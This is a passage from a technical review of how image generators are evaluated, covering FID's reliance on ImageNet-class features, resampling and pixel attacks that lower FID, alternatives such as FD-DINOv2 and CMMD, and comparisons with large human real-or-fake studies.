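The weights fitted to all 2,048 features do not show which aspects of those features lowered FID. To find out, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced each picture's features with a list of 1,000 zeros and ones. The list has a 1 for each of the $N$ classes that Inception ranks highest and a 0 for the rest, so it ignores the actual probabilities. They fitted the weights to these lists, then computed FID on the usual features.

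With lists like these, the mean and covariance have a simple meaning. The mean of entry $i$ is $q_i$, the share of pictures that have class $i$ among their top $N$. The covariance of entries $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Sigma_{ij}=q_{ij}-q_iq_j$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the share of pictures that have both classes among their top $N$. Matching the covariance therefore means matching how often two classes, such as "seat belt" and "sunglasses", occur together. When $N=1$, a picture cannot have two top classes, so $q_{ij}$ is always zero and the covariance adds nothing to the class counts. As expected, the result for $N=1$ was close to that of the simpler Top-1 experiment.

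FID on the portraits fell steeply as $N$ rose from 1 and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 reached with all the features. FD-CLIP stayed almost constant. The other four collections showed the same pattern.

Matching any $N$ classes might have lowered FID as much as matching the top $N$, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues repeated the fitting with $N$ classes from the middle of each picture's ranking as a control. FID fell much less. Much of the score therefore depends on the few classes that Inception ranks highest and on which of them appear together. In a portrait, these classes are mostly the accessories highlighted in the heatmaps.

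### A different distance on the same features

Switching from the Fréchet distance to KID's MMD would not have exposed the resampling. On the portraits, the weights that lowered FID by 66% also lowered KID by 87.5%, from 0.00152 to 0.00019, although the fitting never used KID. Across the five collections, KID fell by 87% to 96%.

KID's cubic kernel can't detect some differences between distributions, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which in principle can detect any difference. This MMD fell by 87% to 95%, and the other kernel widths they tried gave similar results.

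KID's larger percentage drop does not mean that it is easier to manipulate than FID, because KID has further to fall. With a limited number of pictures, FID stays above zero even when both sets come from the same distribution, whereas KID is then zero on average. Still, these results suggest that the resampled pictures became much more like the real ones in Inception's feature space generally, not only in the two statistics that FID uses. If people see no improvement, the features are at fault, and applying another formula to them will not help much.

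Other attacks do exploit the distance. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, started from 4,096 copies of a single picture. They altered each copy too slightly for people to notice, so that the set's mean and covariance in Inception's feature space came close to those of real pictures. FID dropped to 11.2% of its starting value and MMD to 12.2%, although the set still looked like one picture repeated thousands of times. The attack was weaker against MIND, the score they propose, which compares the full distributions along many random directions in feature space, but it still cut that score to 31.1% of its starting value.

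Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, did something similar with random noise, adjusting 512 small noise images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features nearly matched those of real photographs. The noise had an FID of 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs, and KID also failed to identify the noise. (Both FIDs are high because the sets are so small.) Chen's own test, which uses the same Inception features but looks at how similar the pictures are within each set, did separate the noise from the photographs, so the features contained information that FID and KID missed.

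These attacks change pixels to reach chosen statistics, which no ordinary generator does by accident. Resampling is closer to what could happen in practice, because one generator's mix of classes may match that of the real pictures better than another's does.

### Whether CLIP is a fair control

The claim that the pictures did not improve rests partly on FD-CLIP falling by only 4%. That could still be a real improvement if FD-CLIP is less sensitive than FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that FD-CLIP can change a lot when quality does. They compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose training used an ImageNet classifier, at similar FIDs. StyleGAN2 produced visibly better faces, and its FD-CLIP was about 40% lower.

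The 40% figure shows that FD-CLIP does respond to differences between pictures, but it comes from two quite different generators, so it does not establish how much FD-CLIP would fall if the same generator's pictures improved slightly. The falls of about 11% for cats and places could also partly reflect real improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the results may have improved in some minor way, and claim only that the vast majority of the fall in FID lies in the null space.

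A more serious objection is that they fitted the weights to Inception's features. Any score improves most when it is being optimised, so comparing the 66% fall in FID with the 4% fall in FD-CLIP exaggerates the difference between the encoders. They also took the real pictures for fitting from the collection that FID uses as its reference set, so FID might fall less against new photographs.

Comparing only the other three encoders is fairer, because the weights were not fitted to any of them. On the portraits, the score fell by 37.0% with ResNet-50, 12.7% with SwAV and 4.3% with CLIP. ResNet-50 and SwAV learned from the same photographs, yet the fall with ResNet-50 was more than twice as large on every collection. This is the study's best evidence that training on ImageNet's labels matters, because fitting the weights to Inception-V3 cannot explain the difference. The score fell by 66.4% with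 Inception-V3 but only 37.0% with ResNet-50, which also suggests that a good part of the fall in FID was peculiar to Inception-V3 rather than common to ImageNet classifiers.

None of this establishes that CLIP has a smaller null space than Inception. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not fit weights to CLIP features, and DINOv2 did not exist yet. The number of features suggests that CLIP could be vulnerable too. The mean and covariance of Inception's 2,048 features contain about 2.1 million separate numbers to match, far more than the 250,000 weights available. The version of CLIP in the study normally produces 512 features, so there would be only about 132,000 numbers to match, fewer than the number of weights. An exact match may still be impossible because weights cannot be negative, but there would be more freedom to lower FD-CLIP than there was to lower FID.

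Other researchers soon adopted CLIP as the safer choice anyway. *Fast Inference in Denoising Diffusion Models via MMD Finetuning* (2023) cites the perceptual null space as a reason to use CLIP features instead of Inception's when improving a generator.

No one appears to have published a resampling attack fitted to CLIP or DINOv2. The closest later studies retrain the generator, which changes the pictures themselves. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), Yang, Geng and colleagues trained a generator to lower FD-DINOv2. FD-DINOv2 fell by 79% and FD-CLIP by 32%, but FID rose from 3.31 to 4.89. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), tuning on Inception features lowered FD-DINOv2 only from 159 to 151, while tuning on DINOv2 features lowered it to 58.3. DINOv2 scores, like FID, therefore improve most when they are the target, and it is unclear how much of that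 improvement people could see.

Chen provides some evidence that encoders trained without labels also have this problem. With both Inception and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, random points drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real features had a lower Fréchet distance than the features of held-out real pictures. Because the points did not come from pictures, this result shows a weakness of the Fréchet distance and does not measure how much DINO overlooks.

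### Where FID remains useful

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They consider a very high FID a fairly reliable sign that training has failed, and they find the score highly dependable for tracking a single training run. The network design and training data stay the same within a run, so the match with accidental classes is less likely to change independently of quality. FID can mislead when two generators differ substantially in design or training, because one may reproduce those classes better for reasons unrelated to quality. In such cases, they advise checking any gain in FID with an encoder not trained on ImageNet's labels.

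They also trust FID for comparing settings of the same generator, such as its learning rate. They base this on the experience of people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models in total, not on an experiment.

Later results show that FID should not be trusted in every setting. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes pictures from written prompts, using the COCO photographs of everyday scenes as the reference set. Taking more denoising steps and following the prompt more strictly each raised the pictures' scores on ImageReward, a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer, but made FID worse.

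Lee and Kim traced two thirds of the rise in FID that came with extra steps to a single direction in the Inception features, which they associate with simpler compositions. With more steps, the generator produced more pictures of a single, uncluttered subject, while many COCO photographs show busy scenes, so the generated set really did move away from the reference set even as its individual pictures improved. A shift towards simpler compositions was also the largest part of the distance in DINOv2 features, so replacing Inception would not necessarily remove this kind of disagreement.

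## Comparisons with human judgments of realism

In the resampling experiments, the researchers relied on their own inspection of the pictures, but ranking generators requires ratings from many people. Stein and colleagues collected over 207,000 judgments in 2023, in what they believed was the largest experiment of its kind. Several later papers reuse their data.

### A real-or-fake test of 41 generators

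Stein and colleagues compared 13 generators trained on CIFAR10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom. They used 100,000 images from most generators, but for eight they used previously published sets of 50,000. Each generator was trained only on images from its own dataset.

Most of the generators were GANs or diffusion models. The rest included transformer-based models, which predict a picture's compressed pieces, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to rebuild pictures from short codes. They also included a normalising flow, which turns noise into a picture through reversible steps, and a consistency model, which is related to diffusion models but needs far fewer steps.

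Each participant judged pictures from only one generator and was told that exactly half of the pictures were real. Participants saw 40 practice pictures, then 200 test pictures in random order, 100 from the generator and 100 from its training set. They had unlimited time to call each one real or fake, and then saw the correct answer. There were 1,036 paid participants, at least 25 for each generator.

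Each generator is scored by its human error rate, the share of the 200 pictures that participants got wrong. A rate of 50% means people were only guessing. The rate includes real pictures mistaken for fakes, because good fakes also make people doubt real photographs. Participants mistook 14.5% of the ImageNet photographs for fakes when the actual fakes came from the GAN StyleGAN-XL, and 32.9% when the fakes came from the most convincing diffusion model, even though both sets of photographs came from the same pool of 2,000.

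Showing the answers could have let participants improve during the test. In preliminary experiments, Stein and colleagues found no significant difference in error rates between the first and second halves.

| Collection | Types of generator, most realistic first |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Diffusion; GANs; VAEs; flows |
| ImageNet | Diffusion; transformers and GANs level |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Diffusion; transformers, GANs and consistency models level |
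| FFHQ | GANs, diffusion and transformers level; VAEs |

"Level" means that the difference was not statistically significant. The tie on FFHQ is weak evidence about diffusion models in general, because the test included only one, alongside six GANs. That model also had an FID of 8.11 instead of the 4.98 its developers had published, and Stein and colleagues could not find out why.

### Where FID disagrees with the ratings

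On ImageNet, all six diffusion models had higher human error rates than all five other generators. FID mixed the two groups.

| ImageNet generator | Type | FID | Human error rate | FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% | 79 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% | 215 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% | 228 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% | 112 |
| ADM-G with upsampling | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% | 111 |
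| ADM-G | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% | 123 |
| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% | 214 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% | 401 |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% | 304 |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% | 203 |
| DiT, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% | 99 |

StyleGAN-XL had nearly the same FID as DiT, but its images were the easiest for human participants to identify as fake. FD-DINOv2 ranks every diffusion model above every non-diffusion generator, as the participants did.

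The bedroom pictures are an even clearer example. ADM, a diffusion model, had an FID of 2.20 and Projected GAN had 2.23, which would normally count as a tie. People misjudged 38.7% of the pictures in the test of ADM but only 14.2% in the test of Projected GAN. ADM also had the better FD-DINOv2 score, 60 compared with 636 for Projected GAN.

Projected GAN and StyleGAN-XL both used pretrained ImageNet classifiers during training, which may have helped them match Inception's features. This cannot be the whole explanation, because BigGAN and the original StyleGAN were trained without such classifiers and still had better FIDs than diffusion models that people found more realistic. BigGAN had a better FID than ADM on ImageNet, and StyleGAN had a better FID than two diffusion models on bedroom images.

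### Results for each encoder

A low score and a high human error rate both indicate a good generator, so a score that agrees with human judgment should have a correlation close to −1 with the error rate. Stein and colleagues found that no common score computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human judgment except on CIFAR10. Generators may be easier to rank on CIFAR10 because its images are only 32 pixels wide and the generators tested ranged from very poor, with an error rate of 9%, to nearly convincing, with 44%.

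DINOv2 gave the best results overall among the replacements. CLIP and MAE also matched human judgments of realism much better than Inception did. DreamSim, which combines three encoders further trained on human judgments of similarity, did too, except on ImageNet. SwAV did relatively poorly, although researchers had proposed it as a replacement for Inception.

MAE's heatmaps looked very different from CLIP's, yet both encoders matched human judgments fairly well. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore a poor guide to how well an encoder will rank generators.

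The size of the encoder also matters. In a name such as ViT-L/14, ViT stands for vision transformer, the letter gives the network's size, and the number gives the width of each image patch in pixels. On the ImageNet generators, scores from CLIP-B/32 and CLIP-B/16 matched human judgments much less closely than scores from the larger L/14 and G/14 versions. The smallest DINOv2, ViT-S/14, was also weaker than the other three, which gave similar results. An "FD-CLIP" score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report gives the exact version. The main comparison used a later CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, not the 2021 original.

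In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) calculated correlations with the same human ratings. An asterisk marks the statistically significant correlations.

| Score | CIFAR10 | ImageNet | LSUN-Bedroom | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | −0.96* | 0.37 | −0.11 | −0.59 |
| FD-DINOv2 | −0.98* | −0.76* | −0.94* | −0.50 |
| CMMD (CLIP features) | −0.96* | −0.67* | −0.98* | −0.20 |
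| MMD on DINOv2 features | −0.93* | −0.46 | −0.95* | −0.79* |

FD-DINOv2 clearly matches human judgments of realism better than FID does on ImageNet and bedrooms. On faces, neither metric correlates significantly with human judgments, though FID's correlation is slightly stronger. This last result fits poorly with the argument against Inception, because the heatmaps suggested that Inception was least suitable for faces.

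A single poor generator, the VAE, explains much of FID's correlation with human judgments on faces. It had an FID of 34.88, while no other face generator exceeded 9.02, and people easily identified its pictures as fakes. Without the VAE, the figures published by Stein and colleagues give weaker correlations of about −0.24 for FID and about −0.33 for FD-DINOv2, so neither score ranked the better face generators well.

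On ImageNet, the Fréchet distance on SimCLRv2 features did even worse than FID, although SimCLRv2 learned without labels. Ristori and colleagues found that this distance had a correlation of 0.52 with human judgments of realism, when the correlation should have been negative.

### Why changing the distance often made little difference

Stein and colleagues also compared three distances on the same features: the ordinary Fréchet distance (FD), a version that corrects for the limited number of pictures (FD∞), and the kernel distance used in KID. With any given encoder, all three ranked the generators in nearly the same order.

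The correction hardly matters because it is about the same size for every generator. A Fréchet distance computed from $N$ pictures is too high by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$:

$$\mathrm{FD}_N\approx\mathrm{FD}_\infty+\frac{c}{N}$$

Stein and colleagues computed the distance for 15 values of $N$ between 5,000 and 50,000 and extrapolated the trend to an unlimited number of pictures. On ImageNet with DINOv2 features, this lowered every generator's score by between 7.8 and 9.3 points. The scores ranged from 79 to 401, so such similar reductions left the order unchanged.

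The kernel distance could have ranked the generators differently, because its cubic kernel also compares the skewness of the two sets of features. But the generators seem to differ mostly in the means and covariances, which both distances measure. On bedrooms with DINOv2 features, the two distances ranked the generators in the same order except for one neighbouring pair. Stein and colleagues suggest that the features may be close enough to Gaussian for the mean and covariance to suffice. The agreement doesn't prove this, because two distances can rank generators alike even when the features are far from Gaussian.

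The choice of distance does matter when the alternative discards more information. Stein and colleagues tried an approximate form of the sliced Wasserstein distance that reduces the covariance matrix to a single number for overall spread. It gave stable results with fewer images, but it matched human judgments poorly and did not seem to change when a generator lost variety.

The MMD results of Ristori and colleagues are another exception. They used a Gaussian kernel with the width that Jayasumana and colleagues had chosen for CLIP. On DINOv2 features, MMD with this kernel did worse than the Fréchet distance on ImageNet (−0.46 against −0.76) but better on faces (−0.79 against −0.50). With the cubic kernel, MMD gave −0.78 on ImageNet and −0.47 on faces, close to the Fréchet distance on both. The encoder had the larger effect in these comparisons, but the distance and its kernel settings can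 still change the result.

Precision was less reliable than the Fréchet distance, even though it is supposed to measure fidelity alone. With DINOv2 features, the consistency model and the diffusion model iDDPM both had a precision of 0.83 on bedrooms, but their human error rates were 15.5% and 29.7%. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, offer a possible reason. In spaces with many features, a few points called hubs become the nearest neighbours of many unrelated points, while others are never a nearest neighbour. Precision is calculated from nearest neighbours, so hubs can make a generated picture appear closer to the real ones than it is. Correcting for hubs made such scores agree better with human assessments.

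### Could the participants be wrong and FID right?

FID measures diversity as well as realism, but the participants judged only realism. If the diffusion models made realistic images with too little diversity, a worse FID score would be justified.

Stein and colleagues tested this with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ pictures, divided by $n$, and uses the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

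$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

A set of 100 identical pictures scores 1, and a set of 100 pictures with nothing in common scores 100.

Raising DiT's guidance setting makes it follow the requested class more closely but reduces variety, which makes it a useful test of the Vendi score because the correct direction of change is known. An increase from 1.5 to 4.0 visibly reduced the variety within each class. The Vendi score should have fallen, but it rose from 89 to 130 when computed on the whole set with Inception features. When computed separately for each class, it fell with every encoder. With DINOv2 features, it fell from 14.2 to 5.6 effective pictures per class, compared with 15.9 for real photographs.

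The class-by-class scores did not support the diversity explanation. For instance, GigaGAN matched the variety of real ImageNet photographs much less closely than most diffusion models did, but it had a better FID than most of them. A weakness of this comparison is that it relied on DINOv2, the encoder that Stein and colleagues recommend.

The two versions of DiT also show why perfect agreement with the participants is the wrong target. Strong guidance raised the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, placing the guided version last of the eleven, while FD-DINOv2 rose only from 79 to 99 and still ranked it second. FID's penalty is defensible for anyone who wants variety. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 gives more weight to fidelity than to diversity, which gives it an advantage in any comparison with ratings of realism.

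That one generator also accounts for FID's positive correlation with the ratings on ImageNet. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.03 for FID and −0.75 for FD-DINOv2. FID on ImageNet is therefore better described as unrelated to the ratings than as reversing them.

Participants may also have mistaken unusual pictures for fakes, which would penalise generators that produce more of them. Stein and colleagues tested this on real photographs by estimating how rare each one was from the spacing of its neighbours in feature space, then comparing this with the share of people who called it fake. The correlations were close to zero on ImageNet and FFHQ.

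On bedrooms, the small correlation of about 0.1 disappeared after removing the 6% of real pictures that people most often called fake. Some of these were computer renderings mixed in with the photographs. On CIFAR10, the correlation computed with Inception features fell only from 0.28 to 0.22, so the explanation is less convincing there.

Generators could also succeed by copying their training pictures. A copy looks real to people and lies close to the reference set in any feature space, so it would improve both a generator's human error rate and its FD-DINOv2. Stein and colleagues looked for generated pictures that were much closer to a training picture, pixel by pixel, than that picture was to its own neighbours. They found that most of the CIFAR10 generators had copied some pictures. They found no conclusive evidence of exact copying on the other three collections, although up to 0.5%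 of DiT's pictures closely resembled a training picture. The method cannot detect a picture assembled from parts of several others.

### How much the correlations can support

Each correlation is computed from only 8 to 13 generators. On ImageNet, a standard 95% confidence interval for FD-DINOv2's correlation of −0.76 is about −0.93 to −0.29, and the interval for FID is about −0.30 to 0.79. The eleven ImageNet generators are also not fully independent, because three are versions of ADM and two are versions of DiT.

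With so few generators, a single one can change the result. On bedrooms, the correlation between the published FIDs and error rates is about −0.13, but it rises to 0.31 without the consistency model, which has a poor FID and a low error rate.

FD-DINOv2's correlation on ImageNet comes largely from separating diffusion models from the other generators. The correlation is about −0.4 among the six diffusion models and about −0.15 among the other five generators, though neither figure is reliable with so few models. The study is therefore good evidence that FID treats diffusion models unfairly as a group and that DINOv2 largely corrects this on ImageNet, but much weaker evidence that FD-DINOv2 can rank two diffusion models against each other.

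Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 after comparing nine encoders on the same generators they then used to show its success. Picking the best of several candidates this way tends to exaggerate how good it is, and a test on new generators with new ratings would remove the problem. Besides correlation, they considered the encoders' heatmaps and preferred DINOv2's, and they selected the L/14 size partly because it agreed with the largest version but needed less compute.

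Ristori and colleagues reused the same ratings, so their results are not an independent test. Their own score illustrates the same risk. They trained a new classifier to distinguish each generator's pictures from real ones, then combined its accuracy with a measure of how strongly its decisions depend on individual pixels. The score correlates significantly with human error rate on all four collections, from −0.69 on ImageNet to −0.96 on bedrooms. But they summarised each picture's pixel values by the median, which worked best against those ratings. With the mean, the correlation on ImageNet is −0.58 and not significant.

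### A comparison in which FID comes out ahead

*Anomaly Score* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2023) reports the opposite ranking of FID and FD-DINOv2 from the same human ratings. FID had a correlation of −0.71 with human error rate, and FD-DINOv2 only −0.54. The paper's own proposed score, based on how an encoder's features respond to small changes in a picture, reached −0.81.

The difference comes partly from which generators they included. They used generators trained on CIFAR10, ImageNet and FFHQ. They left out the bedroom generators, on which FD-DINOv2 has one of its clearest advantages, and the strongly guided DiT, which is FID's worst case on ImageNet.

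They then calculated a single correlation across all three collections. This assumes that a given score means the same thing on each, which is not true of FD-DINOv2. A CIFAR10 generator with a score of 306 had a human error rate of 39%, while an ImageNet generator with a score of 304 had an error rate of 22%. Differences like this weaken the overall correlation even when the score ranks the generators well within each collection. CIFAR10 also had more generators than either other collection, and it is the one on which FID works well.

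When Stein and colleagues' published figures for the same generators are combined, the correlations with human judgments are nearly equal, at about −0.56 for FID and −0.52 for FD-DINOv2. Hwang and colleagues may have found a larger gap because they used only 10,000 generated pictures per generator. They themselves note that FID does poorly on ImageNet. Since researchers normally compare generators trained on the same dataset, the correlations within each dataset are more relevant than the combined one.

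Hwang and colleagues' result on faces is harder to dismiss because it agrees with the weak result found by Ristori and colleagues. On FFHQ alone, the correlation between FD-DINOv2 and human judgments was only −0.38.

### Raters who placed a GAN level with a diffusion model

In an independent study, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people whether generated pictures looked photorealistic, and reached a different conclusion about GANs and diffusion models. The figures from Stein and colleagues measure something else, so only the two studies' rankings can be compared.

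| ImageNet generator | Rated photorealistic (Yang and colleagues) | Human error rate (Stein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DiT | 67% | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 67% | 15.3% |
| GigaGAN | 65% | 21.2% |
| ADM-G | 57% | 24.8% |
| ADM | 45% | 26.6% |

Among the twelve ImageNet generators that Yang and colleagues tested, a better FID almost always came with an equal or higher human rating. The main exception was a version of a GAN called ICGAN that receives a class label. Its FID was 7.50, compared with 15.60 for the version without labels, but people rated the two almost the same.

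The two studies probably disagree because they gave people different tasks. Participants in the larger study knew the real collection, practised on 40 pictures and learned after every answer whether they were right. They could discover a generator's typical faults, and Salimans and colleagues had already found that feedback makes people better at this. Stein and colleagues criticise the other study for giving its raters no training or knowledge of the real pictures, and for leaving "photorealistic" open to interpretation. Those raters may have given something closer to a first impression, which is also a legitimate meaning of realism. The claim that FID is unfair to diffusion models therefore depends partly on measuring realism by how reliably practised viewers can spot fakes.

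In both studies, people judged Projected GAN's pictures less realistic than those of some generators with worse FIDs. Yang and colleagues found that Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2 on faces, 3.39 against 3.66, but only 39% of its pictures looked photorealistic, compared with 45% for StyleGAN2. In a direct comparison, people chose StyleGAN2's pictures 55% of the time. On photographs of churches, Projected GAN had a slightly better FID than a generator called Aided-GAN, but people preferred Aided-GAN's pictures 57% of the time. In the larger study, people also found Projected GAN's faces easier to spot as fake than those of a version of StyleGAN2 with a worse FID.

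Yang and colleagues propose using several encoders at once. They started with twelve and tested each by selecting pictures to match Inception's class counts, as in the resampling experiments. They removed the encoders whose scores improved, along with those that largely duplicated others. This left ConvNeXt, RepVGG, SwAV, an ordinary vision transformer, MoCo-ViT and CLIP. ConvNeXt, RepVGG and the vision transformer were trained with labels, so encoders trained that way can also resist this kind of selection. DINOv2 was not among the candidates.

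Averaging the Fréchet distances would have let the encoders with the largest numbers dominate. BigGAN, for example, scored 239 with MoCo-ViT and 3.35 with CLIP. Yang and colleagues therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has a fixed maximum:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares the pattern of similarities among real images with the pattern among generated images, and a higher score is better. Averaged over the six encoders, HSIC ranked StyleGAN2 and Aided-GAN above Projected GAN, as people did, and gave the two versions of ICGAN nearly equal scores.

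The formula compares the similarity of real pictures $i$ and $j$ with the similarity of generated pictures $i$ and $j$, but nothing links a real picture to the generated one with the same number, so reordering either set can change the result. The study also changed the encoders and the distance together, so its agreement with people does not show which change was responsible.

### Newer generators

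The generators in both 2023 studies are now old, and the real-or-fake test is less useful for the best current ones. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether people could recognise generated images made to look like legal evidence, such as receipts. People correctly flagged 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 83.1% from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51.0% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro. They also flagged more than 27.5% of the real images in every category, so some of their correct answers reflected general suspicion.

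Once people can only guess whether images from several generators are real, their error rates can't be used to rank those generators. People can still prefer one generator over another when they compare the two directly, as in the ratings Jayasumana and colleagues collected for the text-to-image generator Muse.

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues focused on texture, where they believe images from current generators still differ from photographs. They argue that CLIP and DINOv2 are also poorly suited to judging texture, because they are trained to ignore small changes in appearance. Their score, TRIG, uses a network trained to distinguish real textures from generated ones. In two human studies, it matched people's judgments better than the competing scores did.

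Four of their ImageNet generators also appear in the 2023 ratings, so the scores can be roughly checked against the judgments of people who had no part in developing TRIG. Those participants found DiT most realistic, followed by ADM-G, with BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL close together at the bottom. CMMD gives the same order but separates the last two. TRIG also puts DiT first but ranks ADM-G last, and FID places StyleGAN-XL second. Four generators are too few to choose between the scores, but these results suggest that a measure of texture can miss other cues people use to recognise a fake.

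## Controlled degradations, and whether the features or the distance is at fault

Generators differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a score disagrees with human ratings. A more controlled test is to degrade one set of images by a known amount and see whether the score gets worse too. Jayasumana and colleagues ran several such tests in 2024 to compare FID with CMMD, their proposed replacement.

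### The tests behind CMMD

CMMD takes its features from ViT-L/14, the largest of the original CLIP models, in a version whose input images are 336 pixels wide. It compares these features by MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000. Jayasumana and colleagues found that other kernel widths gave similar trends.

Jayasumana and colleagues ran their main test on Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines a whole picture over a series of steps. The full version takes 24 steps to make a small picture and 8 more to enlarge it. For the degraded version, they stopped the first stage after 20 steps and the second after 3. Both versions started from the same random seeds, so each pair of pictures had the same content and raters could focus on quality. Three raters judged each pair for 1,633 prompts, and a version won if at least two of them chose it.

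| Measure | Full Muse | Stopped early | Version ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won with human raters | 92.5% | 6.9% | Full |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 | Stopped early |
| FID corrected for sample size | 20.16 | 17.19 | Stopped early |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 | Stopped early |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 | Full |

The raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, yet FID and KID both gave better scores to the version the raters rejected. The choice of stopping point does not explain this. Over Muse's eight upscaling steps, the pictures visibly improved and CMMD improved at every step, but FID got worse.

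The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, were less one-sided. Both scores improved with each step while the pictures were still very noisy. Over the last five of 100 steps, CMMD kept improving, but FID got worse in the final two.

In another test, Jayasumana and colleagues damaged finished pictures. They used VQGAN, a network that compresses a picture into tokens, which are entries from a fixed visual vocabulary, and rebuilds the picture from them. Before rebuilding, they replaced each token, with probability $p$, by a random one. At $p=0.2$ the Muse pictures were plainly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD rose from 0.721 to 1.190, as it should. Pictures from Stable Diffusion gave the same pattern.

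They then repeated the token test on real photographs from COCO, with the undamaged photographs as the reference set. FID again fell over the first few levels of damage. An exact copy of the reference set would have an FID of zero, so the procedure must have slightly altered the pictures before the fall began. This result is the hardest to dismiss, because the damaged pictures and the reference set show the same scenes.

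These results seem to conflict with the experiments that made FID popular, in which FID rose steadily with added noise and blur. The kind of damage may explain the difference. Jayasumana and colleagues note that Inception-V3 learned from photographs without extreme alterations, so simple noise and blur change its features a lot. Random tokens distort shapes and textures, but small regions of the image can still look clean. CMMD rose with blur, noise and JPEG compression as well as with random tokens.

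The Muse test compares two versions of one generator, so it does not show how often FID misranks different generators. The raters also saw pictures made from PartiPrompts, a varied list that includes abstract and imaginative scenes, while the scores came from pictures made from COCO captions. The comparison is fair only if stopping early harms both sets of pictures to a similar degree.

The most important limitation is that CMMD changes both the encoder and the distance. KID's failure shows that replacing the Fréchet distance with MMD was not enough with Inception features, but KID uses a cubic kernel and CMMD a Gaussian one. Separating these causes would also require testing a Gaussian-kernel MMD on Inception features and a Fréchet distance on CLIP features.

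Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*. They scored real photographs and pictures from nine generators, then correlated the resulting rankings with human ratings from the HPDv3 dataset. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Encoder | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.65 (FID) | 0.52 (KID) |
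| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.53 (CMMD) |
| DINO, following Stein and colleagues | 0.78 | not reported |

With CLIP features, the two distances matched human judgments about equally well, which suggests that MMD is not the main reason for CMMD's success on Muse. But FID did better than CMMD here, so CMMD's success on Muse does not extend to every set of generators. Ten sources of pictures are also too few to draw strong conclusions from the smaller gaps.

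Jia and colleagues report a similar comparison for six generators from another dataset, AGIQA, but some of its correlations do not match the scores printed beside them. The paper reports correlations with the human ratings of 0.77 for FID and 0.66 for CMMD, but ranking the generators by their published scores gives 0.26 and 0.49.

### What the mean and covariance leave out

The Fréchet distance has a weakness that no encoder can remove, because it uses only the mean and covariance of the features. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated this with points on a plane. They compared a reference, a single round Gaussian cloud, with a mixture of four Gaussian clouds that at first coincided and matched the reference. They then moved the four clouds apart while keeping the mean and covariance of the whole mixture fixed.

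One way to do this is to centre the clouds at the four points $(\pm a,\pm a)$ and give each a spread of $s$ in both directions. The variance of the mixture in each direction is then

$$a^2+s^2$$

and it stays at 1 as long as each cloud shrinks to $s^2=1-a^2$ while it moves outwards. At $a=0.9$, the mixture is only about 7% as dense at its centre as the reference, although the reference is densest there. The two distributions clearly differ, but their means and covariances are identical, so the Fréchet formula gives exactly zero.

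In the experiment, the Fréchet distance stayed at zero through all seven stages, with or without the correction for sample size. The MMD with a Gaussian kernel rose from 0 to 0.59, 5.79, 17.2, 78.9, 202.8 and finally 244.9.

Chen proves that this problem is general. For any distribution of features with some spread, a different distribution exists with the same mean and covariance. If the original is not Gaussian, a matching Gaussian is one example, and if it is Gaussian, one can construct a non-Gaussian match. The proof applies to Inception, CLIP and DINOv2 features. KID's cubic kernel detects more differences, but KID is also zero when the two distributions have the same average for every product of up to three features.

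More pictures do not help either. Chen built an artificial set of features with two separate clusters but the same mean and covariance as the Inception features of real CIFAR10 pictures. With 2,000 points per set, its FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 between two sets of real pictures. With 25,000 points, the FIDs were 2.00 and 1.99.

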